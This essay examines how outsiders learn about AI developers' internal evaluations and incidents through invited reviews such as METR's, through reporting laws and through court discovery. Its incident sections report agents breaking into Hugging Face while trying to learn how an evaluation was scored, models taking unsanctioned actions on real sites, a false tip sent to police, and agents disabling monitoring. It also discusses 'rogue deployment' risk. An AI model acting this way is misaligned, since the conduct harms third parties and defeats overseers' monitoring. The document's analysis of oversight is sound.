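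In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) present a single form that can send the same report to several developers, security bodies and public incident databases. The form went online on July 1, 2026, but they described it as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organizations. Even a complete system would mainly collect examples, and the number of reports would depend both on how often models failed and on how many people knew about the form.

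### Where outsiders have the advantage

Outsiders can often compare companies better than developers can. A developer has only its own logs, while an outside researcher can give the same test to models from every company or, as the AI Observatory does, combine conversations with many of them. For *ThoughtTrace*, 1,058 paid participants chatted with one of 20 models without knowing which, so a brand's reputation couldn't influence their reactions. *DelusionEval* advises against using its results to rank companies, because the models were released at different times. But the test and its shorter conversations are public, so anyone can repeat it on models released in the same month. A donation panel could also follow a person who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini.

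Outsiders can also ask people what they were thinking. The *ThoughtTrace* participants privately noted why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. One who was preparing for a trip found the chatbot's checklist generic, but only asked for a more structured version. A log would show a normal follow-up question but not the disappointment. Leading AI models also had trouble inferring such thoughts from the conversation. The participants were mostly young, well educated and doing tasks of up to ten minutes for pay, so their reactions may not resemble those of someone confiding in a chatbot.

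With users' consent, researchers can find out what happened after a conversation ended. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of the 19 people whose logs they studied, and journalists had independently confirmed some of the events. Their paper also cites Olsen and colleagues, who searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Such notes can record diagnoses and hospital stays, which a developer can't normally see. But they include only people who sought treatment and mentioned the chatbot, and they usually won't contain the conversation itself.

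## What outside reviewers see of internal evaluations and incidents

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders can't see internal evaluations and incident records unless the developer shares them. Some developers now share part of this material with outside reviewers, who publish their conclusions. One of the main reviewers is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. METR accepts donations but no payment for its work.

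### The terms of an invited review

The developer and the reviewer first agree on what the reviewer will study and what it may publish. The developer then supplies documents and data, lets the reviewer interview staff, and sometimes gives it access to unreleased models. The reviewer drafts a report, and the developer can usually redact non-public information before publication. Redaction can remove the evidence readers would need to judge a conclusion, though it doesn't let the developer rewrite the conclusion itself.

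For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. A reviewer with both can judge whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind, but readers also need to be told the answer. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had left out, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

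METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives an unusually open account of the terms under which it was produced. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment," a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could use before it wrote the public report.

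The companies had no right to approve that report, whereas METR had previously had to submit certain evaluations for approval. But they could remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected the work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

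Any company could also leave before approving the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had taken part. Readers therefore know that four companies stayed, but not whether a fifth withdrew, so a company's absence is as ambiguous as silence is in Dye's model. The option to leave unannounced may also have persuaded four competitors to join.

METR's more recent terms allow it to tell readers more about redactions. Under the approach to risk assessment it published on October 14, 2026, a developer can still withhold facts, but METR may disclose whether the developer used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed.

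A day later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access." It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

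METR meets the test on payment, although it acknowledges that developers give it access and free use of their models. Its dependence on access is harder to remove, because nobody can study an unreleased model or an internal log without the developer's permission, and a developer that disliked one review could decline the next. METR also has to withhold some information from most of its own staff. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, with information about unreleased models at the most restricted end. Only the researchers directly involved may have that information, and they refer to the models by codename. Most of their colleagues therefore can't check how they interpret the most sensitive evidence.

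### A staff survey with a missing answer

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its own safety policy. In the February 2026 report, it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6.

METR reviewed that argument and found that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. A small sample can miss a sizable minority. If a company asked 20 randomly chosen employees whether a model could replace a researcher and all 20 said no, up to 14% of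 all staff might still say yes, by the same calculation that shows the limits of what donated chats can rule out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

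A reader with only Anthropic's summary of the survey would have had little chance of spotting the missing answer. But METR notes in its updated review that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, and that METR had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

METR published the updated review because Anthropic planned to revise its report, but recommended reading the original review, which assessed what Anthropic had first released. METR handled a separate report, on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, in much the same way. METR (2026) reviewed both the February 11 text and one it received on March 3, and explained how the two reviews differed. If a reviewer publishes only the final assessment, a company can correct its mistakes without anyone else outside the company knowing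 it made them.

### The public and private August reports

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased model it had no plans to ship. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz welcomed the 186-page document, much of which Anthropic was not obliged to publish. He did so on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst.

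METR could test that assumption on one subject because it also saw a private version of the report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarized the public version. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite than the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from the private figures for one leading indicator. It thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative to the public than "less than 2."

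Since 1.97 is below 2, the indicator doesn't contradict Anthropic's public statement. But the gap is only 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in estimates of this kind. METR calculated the figure from a single indicator, and it is not Anthropic's overall estimate.

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this sort of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani quote METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

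This comes close to selective disclosure, since Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of 2 but left out its admission that it might have. The evidence doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic's private estimate also leaned below 2, and the company itself gave METR the version that revealed the difference. On November 10, five days after the review, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1, the filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. It is unclear whether METR's review prompted the announcement, but someone who had read only the August report would have had little reason to expect it.

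### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which includes measures of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

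Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those whose results software or another model can grade. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025.

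| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Months of earlier progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising | 24 (16 to 36) |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 23 (18 to 34) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 17 |

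The low end, 1.1, would mean almost no acceleration. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores suggested, which would make the recent rise look too steep, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Nobody knows how well progress on gradable tasks carries over to messier work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

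METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that the staff had no consensus. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the training run. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

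METR's factor of 2 also differs from the one in the August report. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), or somewhat more if it was already helping in the earlier period. METR's central estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's August statement, although it is uncertain enough that the true figure could be above 2.

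Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. The internal scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these trends, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

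METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the details were confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers." METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

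The redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. METR reported finding no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that was holding back Anthropic's progress. That finding is central to judging whether the acceleration will continue, but readers can't examine the reasoning behind it. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity would have made publishing the evidence more useful, because another expert might have interpreted it differently.

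Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably welcome news that its models were improving twice as fast, so it had no obvious financial motive to make its progress look slower. A detailed account of how it had sped up would be valuable to competitors. Publishing one could also speed up the whole industry, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged in September to slow down. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

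This is a much weaker reason for withholding the evidence from someone who would keep it confidential. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and science committee of the UK House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. White (2026) replied for the company on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called the difficulty of verifying METR's work "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

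Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day. Byrne accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets but argued that it did not prevent confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic's December 4 letter did not raise the risk of leaks, though the company might reasonably worry about them, since a committee has many members and little experience of guarding training data. Anthropic had already trusted METR with the same material.

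A few weeks before the assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra reasons that the science of AI risk is too immature for a reviewer simply to certify that a company is safe. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress than employees do, need the evidence to form their own views. Publishing it also lets them judge the reviewer, which makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one. Cotra adds that competitors can learn from each other's published safety measures, because exchanging details in private is legally and socially difficult.

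That last benefit conflicts with Anthropic's wish not to help its competitors, at least when the evidence covers safety measures and training methods together. Sometimes the two can be separated. For example, a company could explain how it monitors its agents without explaining how it trains them. The November assessment was about the speed of research, so its evidence was probably among the hardest to publish.

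### Who learned of the incidents, and when

Outsiders generally depend on the developer even more for information about incidents than for test results, because they may not know that an incident has happened. Several incidents in 2026 became public in quite different ways.

| Incident | When it happened | Who held the model's logs | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real computer system | January | Anthropic | Anthropic, September 9 |
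| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI | METR's investigation, August 26 |
| Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in a UK government test | By early August | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | The institute, August 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip | July | Anthropic | Anthropic's report on such actions, October 9 |

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI / Hugging Face hacking incident* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

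Hugging Face would have had traces of an intrusion on its own systems. The agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records, so METR could comment on motive only because OpenAI cooperated. METR included an appendix on its methods but did not share its code or prompts. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can still interpret the incident about as well as someone at METR.

Legislators had less information. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, cited wide reporting of the break-in in a letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked the minister for AI what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) also quotes OpenAI's account of a July 19 episode in which five agents obtained private grading code from the company's own research computers. Because OpenAI owned those machines, no outside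 organization could have noticed the intrusion and reported it.

Anthropic found one of its incidents because it was preparing for a review. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests before disclosing three break-ins on July 30. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts showed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic had exclusive control of this evidence but did not know about the break-in for about seven months.

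Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. METR itself hadn't discovered the January break-in, but without the review Anthropic might not have looked at those transcripts until much later, if at all.

In the UK government test, the outside tester knew about the incident before the developer did. The UK AI Security Institute published an account of it on August 4, from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and was running it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, reports that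 the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. A tester that runs the model itself has its own record of what happened and doesn't have to wait for the developer to find the incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less serious cases, in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real websites. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, and that it had briefed the White House and notified each agency. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

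One of the organizations was soon identified as the Philadelphia police. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, as reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026). The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable."

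During those two months, the police had the tip, and Anthropic had not read the log that explained it and showed it was false. If the tip had looked more convincing, detectives might have spent time on it. Outsiders can't verify that the other cases had minimal impact, because they don't know which agencies to ask. Those agencies can dispute that description now that Anthropic has notified them.

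### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that all three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

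Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The two accounts could both be at least partly true, because someone whose job includes talking to a reviewer can still share something that company policy forbids. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policy to judge whether that happened, and OpenAI controls access to at least its internal records of both.

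In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who is unsure what is allowed has a good reason to tell a reviewer less, or to ask a manager before answering, and the reviewer would have no way to identify what was left out.

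### Access by permission

The UK institute is a government body with the expertise to test Anthropic's latest model, but it needed the company's agreement to do so. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit the model for testing. Five weeks earlier, the institute had published its account of Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions. The timing doesn't prove that the publication led to the refusal, and the two organizations continued to work together.

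Companies have made promises that could make it more awkward to refuse evaluators access. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both said they support giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. Amodei named METR as a suitable choice, which is reasonable given its expertise but also means that a company under review is helping to select its reviewer.

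Even a reviewer with an employee's level of access doesn't get a complete list of evaluations and incidents, like the list of antidepressant trials the FDA had. METR can ask for documents and learn of others through interviews, but it can't ask for the results of a test that nobody mentions, just as the FAA couldn't ask about a Boeing simulator session it didn't know about. A developer could exploit this to mislead a reviewer, and one with poor records could do so by accident, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins shows.

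Compulsory access would fix some of this, but reviewers might lose the staff's help in interpreting what they receive. METR had time with researchers who could explain what Anthropic's internal figures meant. A regulator with a subpoena could get the same figures, or millions of pages of them, from a company whose lawyers had told the staff to volunteer nothing. Coglianese and colleagues defended informal contacts between agencies and industry on similar grounds.

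Invited review therefore works well for correcting what a cooperative developer tells the public. Reviewers caught the error in the February survey and the missing qualification in the August report, neither of which an outsider could have found by testing Claude. It works poorly for learning about a developer that doesn't want scrutiny, because the company can decline, or quietly withdraw once it sees what the review is likely to find. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026, but it can include only companies that agree to take part again.

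## What reporting laws and courts can compel

Reporting laws and court orders can require a developer to disclose evidence without its agreement, whereas invited reviewers see only what it agrees to show them. Courts have forced technology companies to hand over evidence they wanted to withhold. The reporting laws are newer, and California's did not apply to the best-known AI incident of 2026.

### Three reporting laws

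California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), state that not all developers were voluntarily reporting enough, and that the government and the public needed "timely and accurate information." New York's similar RAISE Act is due to follow on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with such a law.

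In the European Union, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine them from August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, but the duty to report applies whether or not a company signs it.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
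|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Signed, not yet in force | In force |
| What developers must report | Death or injury from tampering with a model's weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches |
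| Who receives the report | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymized totals, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from the state office | No automatic publication of incident reports |

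California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A California Assembly committee analysis puts the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the final law also counts serious injuries. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would probably not qualify, but the EU code gives companies ten days to report a death in which their model was involved.

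A California report also contains very little. The developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and plainly, and note whether it involved internal use. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The yearly summary will contain only anonymized, aggregated information, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The statute's text, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity. In 2027, Californians might learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not whose models caused them.

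### Who decides that an event counts

Under all three laws, the developer is the first to decide whether to report. In announcing the RAISE Act, Governor Kathy Hochul described a 72-hour deadline that starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident. No deadline would have helped with the January break-in that Anthropic overlooked until August, because the company didn't know it had an incident to report.

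The Hugging Face break-in showed how much can fall outside the definition. A deputy director of California's emergency office testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53, according to Mission Local. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, similarly concluded that state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that any required disclosure would have needed very little detail. The agents had attacked another company, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

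KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Without OpenAI's announcement, the state might have known about the break-in but not that an AI developer was responsible. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This suggests that developers don't always prefer weak reporting rules, although a company that has already disclosed its own incident also benefits if its rivals have to disclose theirs.

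Deception is harder to classify. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether that materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI has to decide first, using logs the state doesn't have.

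A large developer that wrongly decides not to report an event risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state attorney general can enforce, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the attorney general first has to find out about the event, perhaps from an employee, a victim or a member of the public using the state's reporting channel.

### Why a regulator can't ask

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe a circular problem with regulating AI systems that a company uses only internally. A regulator normally establishes that a law covers a company before demanding information and checking for violations. For an internal system, the regulator often needs that information to establish coverage.

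SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Suppose a little-known company trains such a model and uses it only for its own research. It has no customers who could complain, and no outsider can test the model. The company's training records would prove that the law applies to it, but the state has no basis for demanding them until it has some other reason to think the company is covered.

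The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let the Energy Department demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would need to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper argue that a company could ignore the law for years without detection, unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

New York partly solves this by requiring large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. Registration identifies the companies but not the systems they run. California has no register, but it protects certain employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally.

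OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly large developers, so the circularity is a smaller obstacle with them, but the state still doesn't know which of their internal systems deserve a closer look. SB 53 requires them to send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" they specify, according to the text on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Both state laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either for checking that the summaries are accurate.

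The EU rules have a similar gap. Developers must give the AI Office detailed reports on models they place on the market, but for models used only inside the company, the main document is a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The code requires incident reporting throughout a model's life, so officials could learn of an accident involving a model without having been told what the model can do.

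Supporters of SB 53 see it as a first step. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), describes a system that relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to check their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Its writers know the system well, and some now have a stake in it because one has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives the reports.

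### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out the evidence needed to explain why an AI agent caused harm. The paper groups the possible causes into the system's design, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled the task. An investigator needs three kinds of information to tell these causes apart.

Activity logs should cover all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the user's prompt, the developer's instructions, any web pages the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions. System documentation should identify the exact version and settings and describe recent changes to training. For a serious incident, investigators may also need access to the same version to rerun the events. Finally, they need to know which tools the agent had, what permissions came with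 them and what errors occurred.

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows why a short statement isn't enough. The tip could have resulted from an ambiguous instruction, a misleading web page, a flaw in training or a test that mistakenly gave the model access to a real site. Each cause needs a different fix. The police had only the tip, which was consistent with all four causes.

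Ezell and colleagues propose that developers include redacted logs, the model version and basic facts about the tools in each report, and share the rest of this information only with investigators who ask for it. They also suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making financial decisions. Developers usually keep API traffic for at most 30 days, so an operator that discovers a problem on day 40 may find that the developer has already deleted its copy. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer may never have had a copy, so Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who can get such contracts.

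A model's written reasoning is also limited as evidence, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Investigators can draw a possible explanation from it and test that explanation by running the model again.

### The bind in court

A lawsuit can compel much more evidence than a reporting law can. During discovery, a pretrial stage of an American case, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, even if fewer than 50 people were hurt. The judge weighs how much the evidence would help against the burden of producing it.

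Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied how this works in disputes over AI and other automated systems. They found seven respects in which the company usually has an advantage:

- **Model:** it can run the system, including versions it has withdrawn.
- **Data:** it holds what it used to train and test the model.
- **Documentation:** it has records of why staff designed the system as they did.
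- **Logs:** it can see how the system behaved in use.
- **Expertise:** its staff know what to look for and how to rebut a technical claim.
- **Compute:** it can afford to rerun large tests.
- **Infrastructure:** it has the software needed to search and analyze everything else.

Cen and colleagues argue that debates over access often overlook expertise, compute and infrastructure. A family that won access to a company's logs would need all three to use them.

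The claimant also faces what Cen and colleagues call a Catch-22. To get the evidence, the claimant has to show why it is needed, but the facts that would show this are often in the evidence itself. They call it "privatization of proof" when a private company controls the evidence and can demand a justification that only the evidence would supply.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software, sued the company for discrimination. When the plaintiffs asked for the results of bias tests on one screening tool, Workday replied that none existed because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model." The plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical testing for bias, but the court accepted the company's answer. Workday also claimed legal privilege over audits that its lawyers had directed. A company that can avoid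 disclosure by not testing, or by having lawyers direct the tests, has the same incentive to remain ignorant that Polinsky and Shavell found in their model.

Workday stored the records of how applicants fared on its servers but said they belonged to the employers that used its software. The employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday. Someone harmed by a chatbot that an operator had built on another company's model could be sent back and forth between the two companies in the same way.

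Plaintiffs can sometimes overcome this problem. One of Mobley's rejections arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The judge found that the speed and pattern of the rejections made it plausible that the screening was automated, which let the case proceed to discovery.

### Source code in 24 criminal cases

For years, courts have had to decide whether defendants can inspect the source code of TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a suspect's DNA is in a mixed sample. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the two sides contested access, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21.

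In a 2015 California case, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, the court reasoned that published descriptions and validation studies gave the defense enough to challenge the TrueAllele program. But a description of a method doesn't reveal every choice made in the code. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed with the California court's conclusion in *State v. Pickett* (2021), noting that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered to support it.

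The defense in *Pickett* could also point to a similar program called FST. Experts who audited FST's code had found an undisclosed choice that was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt. They had access to the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release. All three courts that granted access to TrueAllele had heard evidence that independent reviews of comparable software had found errors. Defendants could therefore argue convincingly for access to one program only after someone had overcome a developer's objections to the review of a similar one.

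The survey is evidence that courts readily accept a developer's own account of its system, and they did so under several legal standards for scientific evidence. It is weaker evidence about whether a chatbot user could obtain logs. The cases were criminal ones about source code, often involving a company that was not a party, and Cen and colleagues counted only disputes that courts had to resolve. The 21 refusals therefore don't mean that a chatbot user has a one-in-eight chance of obtaining logs.

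### A test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test to make these decisions more consistent. The judge first asks whether the claimant cannot prove the claim with the evidence they have now but could with the company's level of access. If the claimant already has enough evidence, or could not prove the claim even with that access, the judge denies the request.

Next, the judge compares the request with a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the behavior at issue. The request passes if

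benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access another way. The risk is what the company could lose, weighted by how likely the loss is.

Suppose a family claims that a chatbot encouraged a relative's delusions, and the baseline is permission to test the same version of the chatbot. Recreating that access would cost the family $2 million, and the company faces a 2% chance of losing a $10 million trade secret, or $200,000 on average. The baseline ratio of value to the family to risk for the company is therefore 10. A sample of logs without names might be worth $6 million to the family and carry an average risk of $500,000. It passes because its ratio is 12, which is above the baseline. A request for every log, worth $8 million with an average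 risk of $2 million, fails because its ratio is only 4.

In the last step, the company can offer an alternative, such as a neutral expert or a secure computer on which the family's experts can search. The alternative must serve the same purpose and keep the ratio at least as high. The company can even refuse access and accept an adverse inference, meaning the judge or jury may assume the missing evidence was unfavorable. The court would then treat silence with the skepticism that Milgrom's unraveling result requires.

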